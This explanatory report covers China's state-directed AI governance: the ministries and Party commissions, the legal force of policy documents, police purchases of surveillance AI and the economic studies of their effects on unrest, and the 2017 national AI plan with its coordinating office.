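# China's state-directed AI governance: the national expert committee, the ministries, and the link to surveillance and social stability

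## The Chinese party-state and what it means by social stability

The Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs plan, fund and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in China. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in 2017. Since 2021, regulators have written some of the world's first binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. Officials present AI as a source of economic growth but also warn that it is a danger to national security and domestic order.

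Scholars disagree about who directs China's AI policy and why, and above all about how much the Party's wish to control society explains it. Several agencies share the work of governing AI, and they often compete. The science ministry's national committee, which the ministry set up in 2019, only advises, although a common account puts it in charge.

### Party commissions, the State Council and the ministries

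The Party and the state run interlocking hierarchies from Beijing down to small towns, and writers on Chinese politics call the pair the "party-state". The Party leads while the government handles administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a guide for members of the US Congress. The Party's leader outranks the government's at every level, so a provincial Party secretary outranks the provincial governor. The seven-member Politburo Standing Committee sits at the top. One of its members, Premier Li Qiang, heads the State Council, which includes the ministries.

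Six agencies matter most for AI. The description of their roles here largely follows *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, an overview of the bureaucracy by Carnegie Endowment researcher Matt Sheehan.

- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST, the science ministry) plans and funds research, and it took the lead in carrying out the 2017 plan.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and it has written and enforced most of the binding rules on AI.
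- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the planning commission) plans the economy and since about 2023 has coordinated AI policy across the ministries.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT, the industry ministry) looks after industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and handles the law-enforcement side of AI regulation.
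- The Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service, takes part in AI testing that concerns cyber vulnerabilities.

The planning commission, despite its name, is a State Council agency. The Party's own central commissions, by contrast, are committees of senior officials, each responsible for one field of policy. Two of them are directly relevant to AI. The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission took its present form in 2018 and uses the CAC as its office. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023, translated by CSET) created the Central Science and Technology Commission and made the science ministry its executive body.

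A ministry in this position does the commission's staff work and carries out its decisions, but the commission outranks it because of who chairs it. Nis Grünberg explains in *The CCP's nerve center*, an analysis for the Berlin think tank MERICS, that bureaucratic rank decides a great deal in Chinese government. Ministries of equal rank can block one another for a long time over responsibility or money. When the chair of a commission outranks all its members, no member can openly challenge its decisions. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the science commission, while the science minister directs only its office. Cai Qi, another of the committee's seven members, chairs the cyberspace commission, a post previously held by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary.

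This gives the commissions political authority without a regulator's ordinary tools. They have no legal means of enforcement and no outside oversight, as Hope, Johnson and colleagues point out in *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*. In June 2025 the Politburo told such bodies to focus on planning, discussion and oversight and not to take over other bodies' functions, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025). The ministries, the CAC and the planning commission, one level down, have issued almost all AI regulations. In Sheehan's account, the bodies above them matter for direction and approval but seldom work on the details of a rule. He calls parts of his map informed speculation. For instance, the leadership never publicly announced the planning commission's coordinating role, and outsiders do not know exactly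 how it works.

### Which documents bind

Chinese AI policy documents differ greatly in legal force, but English-language reporting tends to call them all "rules". The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which sets out who may make law, determines how the higher-level documents rank.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding; overrides everything below |
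| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; overrides ministry rules |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | Ministries and other authorised agencies, alone or jointly | Binding within the agency's field |
| Plan or programme | State Council | Sets goals for officials; few specific duties for anyone else |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies | Binding only if mandatory |
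| Ethical principles | Expert committees | No penalties |

China has no general AI law. The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft. In November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the planning commission, was still promising to speed up comprehensive legislation, as Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). In the meantime, most AI regulation comes from departmental rules, which rank below laws.

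In Article 91, the National People's Congress barred ministries from using such rules to reduce people's rights or add to their obligations without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. The AI rules therefore often rely on three older statutes: the Cybersecurity Law (2017), the Data Security Law (2021) and the Personal Information Protection Law (2021). These statutes carry fines and other penalties, as Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) note in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, a study for the LeidenAsiaCentre in the Netherlands.

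When a matter falls to more than one department, Article 92 calls for either a State Council regulation or a joint rule. This partly explains why several agencies sign AI rules. Four issued the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms: the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. Co-signing also has a political purpose, as it gives rival agencies a stake in the rule and adds to the means of enforcing it, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). Rules from different departments have equal legal force, and the State Council settles conflicts between them. The CAC's lead in regulating AI therefore comes from its field of work and its political connections rather than from higher legal rank.

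Party bodies can also make binding state rules. A 2023 amendment to the Legislation Law expressly lets bodies named in national law issue departmental rules. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023), a commentary on the amendment, gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. More often, the Party sets policy and state bodies then write the rules. In 2020 its Central Committee published a programme on the rule of law that called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The programme was outside the formal hierarchy of laws, but the CAC and its co-signatories issued rules on both subjects within two years.

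State Council plans guide officials in a similar way. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call them "wish lists". The 2017 plan, for example, set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030 and left the concrete measures to others. A company that ignores a plan breaks no law, but it may miss out on a lot, because ministries and local governments turn plans into grants, cheap land, public contracts and pilot zones.

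Under the National People's Congress's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), companies must follow mandatory standards, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. All industry and local standards are recommended. A vice minister of industry said in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, but this is not a count of binding rules. A recommended standard can still come close to binding in practice if the regulator uses it to judge whether a product passes a compulsory test, and the CAC has its own technical standards for testing AI models.

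Ethical principles, such as those the expert committee issued in 2019, have the least legal force. Lawyers call such texts soft law because they have official weight but no penalties.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", terms English speakers usually use to distinguish accidents from attacks. A Chinese official can use the same word for faulty software, a hacked server and a threat to the state. Qiao-Franco and van Beek observe that Xi's use of it includes national security.

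*Anquan* can be translated as "safety" or "security", and the choice can change how a rule reads. The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms requires developers of certain systems to complete an *anquan* self-assessment. An "algorithm safety" report suggests a check for defects and harm to users, while an "algorithm security" report suggests a check for threats to networks or the state. The requirement applies to algorithms with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", in Sheehan's translation, and this scope favours the political reading. But the rule also protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets and users whom an app might draw into addiction or overspending, so neither English word covers everything the rule addresses.

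Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used the word in its broadest sense in a 2026 article. He warned that hostile forces were spreading political rumours with generative AI and called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also discussed software vulnerabilities, leaks of personal data, foreign limits on technology exports and the conduct of war.

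*Anquan* also appears in a formula that recurs in official statements on AI, "coordinate development and security". Xi gave the reasoning in a 2015 speech: "Security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security". On this view, officials should pursue both at once and never sacrifice one for the other. The planning commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, applied the formula to AI in July 2026. He compared the technology to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, as TMTPost reported in *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. He also spoke of keeping a "dynamic balance" between the two aims, which comes close to admitting that they can conflict.

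The formula's goals do conflict, and it doesn't say how to weigh them. Qiao-Franco and van Beek judge that the science and industry ministries generally favour looser rules and the CAC stricter ones. Each can quote the same phrase in support. Policies from 2015 to 2018 mostly promoted AI, while those from 2019 onward showed more concern with risk. The duties and exemptions an agency wrote are a better guide to what it wanted than the formula in its preamble.

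### Social stability, stability maintenance and social governance

Social stability (*shehui wending*) is the official aim of preventing protest, disorder and organised opposition, as well as crime. Public safety is narrower and concerns harm to people and property, such as a robbery or a fire. Officials may treat a peaceful march by unpaid workers as a threat to social stability, even though it hurts nobody, because it brings people together around a grievance.

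The Party's Commission for Political and Legal Affairs oversees the handling of both crime and political opposition. It supervises the courts, the prosecutors and the ministries of public security, state security and justice. In March 2026 a former minister of state security led the commission and the minister of public security was his deputy, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Some AI rules are just as broad. Under the 2022 rule on synthetic media, generated content must "adhere to the correct political direction" and must not "disturb economic and social order". A joke about a leader could break the first condition even if it harms no one, while a forged video that sets off a bank run could break the second. Sheehan puts control of information first among the aims of China's early AI regulations and says the Party hopes this control will bring political and social stability.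 Regulators use the term "content security" for keeping forbidden material out of online services and AI output, and the word for "security" is again *anquan*.

Stability maintenance (*weiwen*) is officials' work to achieve social stability. It includes policing, administrative pressure and propaganda, and much of it takes place before anyone has committed an offence. Social governance (*shehui zhili*) is a broader and milder term for managing communities and public services, including the early detection of disputes and unrest. The duties of the Party's Central Social Work Department, also created by the 2023 plan that CSET translated, give an idea of its range. The department guides the handling of petitions, through which people bring complaints to the authorities. It also collects suggestions from the public, guides the running of urban and rural communities, and oversees volunteer services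 and trade associations.

Local governments in many countries do most of these things. The overlap with stability maintenance is easiest to see in petitions. A complaint about unpaid wages calls for an answer, but officials can also use it to predict where a protest might start. A city may buy AI for "social governance" to answer complaints sooner or to spot organisers sooner, and one system can do both. Similarly, police can use the same camera network to find a thief or a protester. The official label on a purchase is therefore weak evidence of its purpose. Better evidence is what police forces bought, when they bought it and what happened afterwards.

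## Police purchases of AI and their effects, 2005 to 2020

Chinese police had been buying digital surveillance for about two decades when regulators issued the first AI rules in 2021. They started with databases, then added street cameras and, in the 2010s, facial recognition software. The 2017 plan endorsed AI as a tool for social stability, but police forces were already large customers. Economists and political scientists have since used government purchase and spending records to test whether unrest drove the purchases and to measure their effects.

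### Databases, cameras and watch lists

The Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a national police information system, in 1998, and the central government began funding it in 2001. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes a local installation. One database held each resident's photograph, identity number, address and household members. Another listed people whom the police watched closely as possible threats to social stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports scanned identity cards. If a petitioner on the watch list booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police bureau, which sent officers to stop the journey. Other software searched websites and forums for keywords and reported signs of unrest. Little of this was AI in today's sense, because the software matched names to a list and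 officers acted on the matches.

The police ministry's urban camera programme, Skynet (*tianwang*), dates from 2005. From 2006 the ministry and provincial governments also ran camera pilots, called the 3111 Initiative, in about 660 counties and urban districts. The systems fed street video to the police, who at first watched it live or searched recordings after an incident. Facial recognition later let them compare faces in the video with police photographs and pursue a person who was still nearby.

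Sharp Eyes (*xueliang*) extended the networks to villages and small towns. In 2015 nine central agencies, including the planning commission, set a target of covering all key public areas with cameras by 2020. The programme's name comes from a Mao-era slogan about the sharp eyes of the masses, and some villages applied the slogan directly by letting residents watch the feeds on their televisions or phones and report what they saw. Neighbours and village officials, as well as the police, could then act on the video.

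### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, combined such sources in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The most detailed account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials used to access the platform, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered it.

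The platform tracked the location of phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials who visited homes entered more details, including a person's height in centimetres and the colour of the family car. In an interview about the app, Human Rights Watch (2019) also mentioned blood types and package deliveries.

The software flagged behaviour its designers considered abnormal. It could flag people for using a phone registered to someone else, using a lot of electricity, or leaving their registered area without police permission. The app labelled 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. It also prompted officers to investigate the relatives of people who had a new phone number or foreign links.

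Local police and other officials carried out these investigations and filed reports through the app. The system also listed people for officials to consider detaining. Depending on the supposed threat, a person might be barred from travelling, put under house arrest or sent to a "political education" camp. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to one million people. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to file reports even when they had found nothing.

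The researchers had no password for the app and did not connect to the platform's servers. They have strong evidence of what the designers wanted officials to look for, but they can't determine what share of flags led to detention or how many were wrong. Many of the behaviours flagged in the code had no clear connection with terrorism, which makes it hard to believe Chinese officials' claim that the systems targeted terrorists "with precision". Human Rights Watch considers Xinjiang's systems particularly intrusive but similar in basic design to those police were planning and building elsewhere in China. The mass detention that followed the flags happened only in Xinjiang.

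### The suppliers and the American sanctions

Hikvision and Dahua made most of their money from cameras and recording equipment. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu specialised in facial recognition software, which they sold to shops, banks and phone makers as well as to the police. Subsidiaries of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied the Xinjiang platform and developed its app. CETC is also Hikvision's largest shareholder, through another subsidiary.

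In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to sell them chips, software or other controlled goods. Twenty were public security bodies in Xinjiang. The others were Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the digital forensics company Meiya Pico and a smaller firm, Yixin. The department cited their part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The listing did not bar the companies from selling to Chinese police. The department had already added CETC and the app's developer to the list in August 2018, but on grounds of national security.

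### Does unrest make the police buy AI?

A purchase alone reveals little about why police made it, so *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines the timing of purchases. If police want facial recognition for political control, they should buy more of it just after unrest.

The economists took their data on purchases from a Ministry of Finance database of 2,997,105 government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. They matched the contracts with 7,837 Chinese firms that produced facial-recognition AI and found 28,023 contracts with public security bodies. One was a 2018 agreement with a city police department in Heilongjiang province for a system covering at least 30 million people. The public security category is broad and includes police departments, border control and stability maintenance offices, as well as the "smart city" units of local governments.

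The researchers measured unrest using the GDELT Project, a database of events extracted automatically from news reports. They found 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 and assigned them to prefectures, the level of government between province and county. About a quarter of the events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

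Their basic model, in simplified notation, is

AI purchases (prefecture *i*, next quarter) = β × unrest (prefecture *i*, this quarter) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error.

The prefecture effect removes permanent differences between places, such as Shanghai being richer than a rural prefecture. The quarter effect removes changes that affect the whole country, such as a national campaign. The coefficient β then measures whether a prefecture buys more than usual after a quarter with more unrest than usual.

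Police bought more AI after unrest increased. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies) preceded a rise in purchases of 0.20 standard deviations. Going by the paper's raw figures, roughly 18 more events were followed by 0.7 more contracts. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, peaked one quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, with a larger coefficient of about 0.43.

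A local economic shock, for example, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues looked for unrest that arose from the weather. They gave an algorithm 18 weather variables, and it chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The chosen predictors were mostly interactions, such as thunder on a day when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted in this way also preceded more purchases, and the estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38.

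This second estimate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the interaction between weather and events elsewhere. Weather alone did not predict purchases, and it did not strongly predict unrest. The estimate also assumes that this interaction affects police purchases only through local unrest. The procedure splits the data at random, and when the economists repeated it with 100 different random seeds, the median estimate was 0.241. That is close to the simple estimate of 0.20, which seems the better figure to remember. The effect had the same direction in every version they report.

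Censorship may also have left gaps in the data, because the database includes only events reported in the news. The economists respond that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that their own event counts closely match those from other sources, including Radio Free Asia. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. I would not rely on the event counts beyond what these checks support, because software coded the events.

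### Does the AI reduce unrest?

Police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison would make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked a narrower question: when the weather favours unrest, does less of it occur in places where the police already have AI? The model is

unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × favourable weather + β₃ × (favourable weather × AI stock) + the same effects and controls as before.

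The AI stock is all the AI the prefecture's public security bodies had bought up to the previous quarter. β₃ measures how this stock changes the effect of favourable weather on unrest, and it should be negative if the technology works. In the basic version it was −0.23, against a weather effect of 0.92, so one standard deviation more police AI reduced the weather effect by about a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought cameras, but cameras without AI had no such effect.

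Two checks support the view that police AI in particular weakened the effect of weather on unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, did not significantly weaken that effect. A history of local unrest, which might have led to other kinds of repression, did not significantly weaken it either.

The statistical support is weaker than for the first finding. In two of the four versions of the basic test, β₃ is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The test also measures how strongly unrest responds to weather, not the total amount of unrest. In average weather, the stock of police AI made almost no difference. As prefectures built up AI and cameras together, they had somewhat more unrest in average weather, and less only when the weather most favoured unrest. The study gives fairly good evidence that AI reduced surges in unrest, but it doesn't establish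 that Chinese cities had less unrest overall.

A police force's stock of AI is not random, even if the weather is. Police who respond to protests by buying facial recognition may also take other measures at the same time. The economists controlled for police hiring, and the estimate hardly changed. They could not control for informants, who appear in neither the purchase records nor the hiring data. If police recruited more informants in the same places and years, some of the effect attributed to AI would be due to the informants.

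The economists claim that AI is one component of the state's coercive capacity. They write that they don't think China's political stability depends mainly on the technology.

### Police contracts and innovation at the firms

A company that supplies facial-recognition software to the police may gain data as well as money. The software improves with more images of faces, and police cameras collect far more of them than any shop or bank can. But the contract also occupies engineers who might otherwise work on commercial products. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tried to find out which effect was stronger.

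The researchers used the same purchase records and the same 7,837 firms. They measured innovation by counting new software and major upgrades, which firms register with the industry ministry. To sort the products into government, commercial and general software, they trained a machine-learning model on 13,000 products they had labelled by hand.

The study compares firms in three ways at once: before and after their first police contract, with and without that contract at a given date, and by how much data the contract offered. It classes a contract as "data-rich" if the prefecture had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. All the firms in the main comparison won a police contract, so the general advantages of winning one should cancel out.

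| Additional software from a data-rich contract, compared with a data-scarce one | Products after three years | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| Government | 2.9 | 51.9% |

Firms that won data-scarce contracts also produced more commercial software afterward, so the 1.9 products come on top of a general rise. The two groups' output did not differ before the contracts, which makes it less likely that police with many cameras chose firms that were already growing faster.

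Still, the firms with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital and had already produced more software than the others. The economists controlled for these differences and for the value and location of contracts. They also ran one test that excluded Beijing and Shanghai and another that excluded firms working in their home province. The results changed little.

The largest gap in the argument is that the economists did not observe any firm receiving police data or training a commercial product on it. They inferred access from the number of cameras nearby. Yang himself called the explanation "our speculation" in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). He thinks firms can use one algorithm for both kinds of customer and so don't have to choose where to put their engineers. That is plausible for face recognition, since matching two images is much the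 same task in a shop and a police station.

*AI-tocracy* examines whether it matters if the police bought the technology because of unrest. Beraja and colleagues classed a police contract as "politically motivated" if unrest in the prefecture had been above the median in the previous quarter. A firm that won its first such contract produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About five of the additional products were commercial.

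A stricter comparison set firms with police contracts against firms that won contracts from other government bodies in equally restive places. The firms with police contracts still produced nearly ten more products. When the economists controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to four and was no longer statistically significant. They object that this control removes part of the effect they want to measure, since a valuable contract is one way police demand helps a firm. When they used weather to identify restive places, the difference of about four products was statistically significant. The benefit to firms seems real, but its size depends heavily on the comparison used.

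Firms with politically motivated contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. That is a large increase because hardly any firm in the industry exports, and the economists found only 176 export deals. They detected no harm to firms without contracts, and in some tests those firms also produced more.

Both studies measure innovation by counting registered products, which gives a minor tool the same weight as an important one, although the results held when the economists counted only major releases or video software. The model that sorted software by customer was right about 72 per cent of the time. Both studies cover only facial recognition, and the economists say they can't tell whether its growth drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI. The findings also don't apply easily to chatbots, which learn mainly from text, so police cameras offer no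 advantage in developing them.

### Arrests, welfare and the older police systems

Xu's study considers how the ability of the police to identify a government's opponents may change how it treats the rest of the population. People in a dictatorship hide what they think, so its leaders can't easily tell determined opponents from the mildly discontented. Xu argues that leaders who lack this knowledge try to win general support by spending on welfare and public services, which he calls co-optation. Surveillance lets them identify and arrest the determined opponents, so by his reasoning it should increase targeted repression and reduce spending on everyone else.

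Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties by comparing places that received the Golden Shield systems at different times. About 40 prefectures completed the first phase by 2005, and the other 280 did so later. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison would predict. In a second model, which allows for past spending having influenced where the system came first, the increase is 3.6 per cent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

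To study arrests, Xu compared counties in the camera pilots with other counties, using a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, with 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. The pilot counties detained about 0.1 more people a year than the others. The average was only 0.13, so the number nearly doubled. The result held when Xu excluded Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that people had learned to hide, but he could not test either idea.

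The evidence on welfare is weaker. After the first phase, welfare spending in the early counties grew by about 31 million yuan less than in the others, and agricultural spending by about 10 million yuan less. There was no clear effect on education spending. For the camera pilots, Xu found fewer hospital beds and lower output of grain, cotton and oil crops, but no significant change in welfare centres or school enrolment. Crop output is an indirect measure of what a government provides, and a county that is urbanising will probably gain cameras and lose farmland for reasons unrelated to repression.

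Most of Xu's data also come from before facial recognition was widespread, so his results show the effects of population databases, identity checks and ordinary cameras. This complicates the economists' account, because police could already find and detain known activists before they had much AI, and AI added to a system that already worked.

Theory doesn't settle whether better surveillance necessarily reduces dissent. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, agrees that surveillance can create a climate of fear, but argues that it can also give citizens a common occasion to coordinate and, in some conditions, increase dissent. Xu's model leaves out this possibility, and the Chinese data don't test it directly.

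### Informants and police organisation

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that technology matters less to Chinese surveillance than people do. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Party built up a fairly small secret police that could mobilise a huge number of civilian informants. Central surveillance data are confidential, so Pei relied on local government reports, police gazettes, leaked documents and interviews with exiled dissidents.

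*Inside China's citizen spy network* (2024), a WBUR radio programme with Pei as guest, estimated that China has up to 16 million informants, from university students to taxi drivers. That would be more than one in a hundred people. The Party's organisation also reaches into companies, universities and neighbourhood associations. The Publishers Weekly review of the book mentions "door-knocking" visits, which officials use to intimidate people.

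Police who have cameras still need informants, who can report, for example, that five people filmed meeting in a restaurant discussed a strike. They also need officials to visit people. Even in Xinjiang, where surveillance technology was most extensive, officials collected much of the data on home visits and carried out the investigations in person.

Xu takes nearly the opposite view of the trend. He argues that modern dictatorships avoid large human spy networks of the East German kind because they cost too much, damage trust and create a bureaucracy that may itself become a threat. He says digital surveillance needs fewer agents. Beraja, Kao and their co-authors provide some support for this view, finding that police forces hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought AI and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

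But fewer new patrol officers doesn't mean fewer informants, and Pei's figures can't show whether informants became more or less useful as cameras spread. Nobody has matched the two kinds of record by place and year. Until someone does, Pei's claim that people matter more remains a well-informed judgement about the whole system. The economists estimate the effect of adding AI to that system, so both can be right. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe human and digital surveillance as merging, with digital technology working through grassroots organisations. The watch-list alert that sends a local officer to the railway station fits this description.

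### How well the systems work

A signed contract is evidence that a police force wanted a system and had the money for it. The purchase records don't show whether the system arrived on time, connected with older databases or was ever used. Police forces also don't publish how many of their facial recognition matches are wrong.

Laboratory tests are a poor guide to how well facial recognition works for the police. Beraja, Kao and their co-authors cite a ranking of facial-recognition accuracy by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which Chinese companies took the top four places. Such a test measures an algorithm on a fixed set of images, but police in a city must also cope with bad light, masks, old photographs and far more alerts than officers can follow up. Even a small error rate produces many false matches when a system scans millions of faces.

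Predicting dissent is harder than identifying opponents. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that digital surveillance can silence people and identify opponents, at least in the short run. It disputes the larger claim that surveillance can spot and prevent dissent on a national scale before it happens. The Xinjiang platform is the closest known attempt, and it compensated for uncertainty by treating a very large number of people as suspects. Under such a policy, false alarms have few consequences for the police and mainly harm the people they detain.

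Surveillance may also work without being accurate, as long as people believe in it. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that constant monitoring makes people regulate their own behaviour and watch one another. They also argue that the effect fades as people get used to the cameras and reassess the risk. Xu found that arrests in pilot counties had returned to the general level by 2017, which might have a similar cause but could equally mean that deterrence had succeeded.

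## The 2017 national AI plan and the science ministry's coordinating office

When the State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, Chinese police were already buying facial recognition, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had large AI programmes. The plan tied these efforts to national goals for 2030 and made the science ministry responsible for coordinating them. The ministry could give few orders, so it worked mainly by awarding research grants and official titles, and it depended on companies and cities that had their own reasons to invest.

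In July 2016 Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major AI research programme, as Li Meng, a vice-minister of science, told reporters at a briefing held by the State Council Information Office (2017). The leadership agreed, and the science ministry, the planning commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan under Vice Premier Liu Yandong, with several hundred experts, some of them from companies. The Politburo Standing Committee and the State Council both approved it before publication.

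### Goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The 2017 plan sets six tasks: research, a "smart economy", an "intelligent society", military-civilian integration, infrastructure and a major research project. It covers fields from polar robots and smart orchards to elder care and the courts. The English wording comes from *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group that translates Chinese technology policy.

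To change the whole economy, the plan relied on research to produce new technology, companies to turn it into products, and trials in factories, hospitals and cities to show what needed improving. Officials were to help with tax relief, public data, technical standards, new university courses and some funding. They also had to divide the plan into annual tasks, name a responsible body for each and review progress.

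Companies kept a good deal of freedom under the plan. One of its four principles, "market-dominant", let them choose their technology and take the lead on product standards. Li Meng told reporters that the government would handle core, large and forward-looking research and leave the rest to companies.

| Deadline | General goal | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
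| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws and the ability to assess AI security |
| 2030 | Lead the world overall and be its main AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

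By official figures, China has already passed its core industry targets for both 2025 and 2030. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, with over 6,200 companies, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target.

The figure is an estimate by the industry ministry, according to Caixin's *China's AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026), and part of that ministry's job is to promote the industry. The State Council did not define "core industry" in the plan, so the ministry may be counting businesses that the drafters would have left out. But if the 2025 target was actually missed, the ministry would have to be using a very broad definition to report a figure three times the target. The target for related industries is much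 harder to check, because the drafters did not specify how much AI a business must use to qualify.

The scientific goals have no agreed measure either. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave a sober view in a lecture to the legislature's standing committee halfway to the first deadline. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, reported that China published the most AI papers in the world but ranked 34th for how often other researchers cited them, adjusted for field. No Chinese firm was in the top ten of a ranking of more than 100 AI chip companies.

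The legal goal for 2025 was modest, and regulators arguably met it with their departmental rules, even without a general AI law.

### An office inside one ministry

The State Council gave overall coordination to an existing committee of senior officials, the leading small group on science and technology reform. The group was to decide major policies and supervise the departments that carried them out. Day-to-day work went to a new office, usually called the Plan Promotion Office, inside the science ministry.

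Accounts differ slightly on when the office was set up and how many agencies took part. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay by two analysts of Chinese technology policy, says the State Council set it up in September 2017 under the science ministry's lead, with 15 other agencies taking part. CSET dates it to a meeting on 15 November and counts 15 ministries and commissions in all. Three of the participating organisations belonged to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. The office coordinated the plan's implementation across ministries, including the large research projects, and dealt with the big technology companies.

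The science ministry was an obvious choice in one respect, because it controlled most of the central government's research money and had run earlier programmes that produced some of the technology behind AI. But it was small and had few state companies or industry bodies under it. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) calls it a "waning" ministry that used AI to stay relevant.

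The office could not overrule ministries of equal rank, and some of its partners had more to offer companies. The planning commission shared responsibility for long-term investment in high technology with the finance ministry. The commission could also quickly give grants to AI firms at its own discretion. It had published a three-year AI plan in May 2016, more than a year before the State Council's. In October 2017 it invited proposals for its own AI projects, including facial recognition and chips. It also announced an industry alliance, which more than 200 companies joined.

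Other ministries wrote their own follow-up plans. The industry ministry's plan covered products and manufacturing up to 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes it as more immediate than the State Council's plan and partly measurable. The Ministry of Education's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018) covered courses and training. The science ministry could ask its partners to report to the Promotion Office, but the industry and education ministries controlled factory subsidies and university degrees.

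The November meeting also launched a 27-member Strategic Advisory Committee to advise on major decisions about AI development. This was a different body from the governance expert committee of 2019. Pan Yunhe, an engineer who specialized in computer-aided design, led it. He and 16 other members each belonged to one of the two national academies, and the rest were three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. CSET found Chinese press reports of only one later event that the whole committee attended, in February 2019. The committee may have met privately, but there is little public evidence that it steered policy as a body.

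Its industry members were more directly connected to the plan. They came from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, iFlytek and the chip company Horizon Robotics. At the same November meeting, the science ministry chose the first four to lead national AI platforms.

### Research money

The ministry's own money went mainly into a major research project called "New Generation Artificial Intelligence". Officials called the arrangement "1+N". The "1" was this project, which covered basic theory and widely useful technology, and the "N" was all the other state research programmes that involved AI, from robots to brain science.

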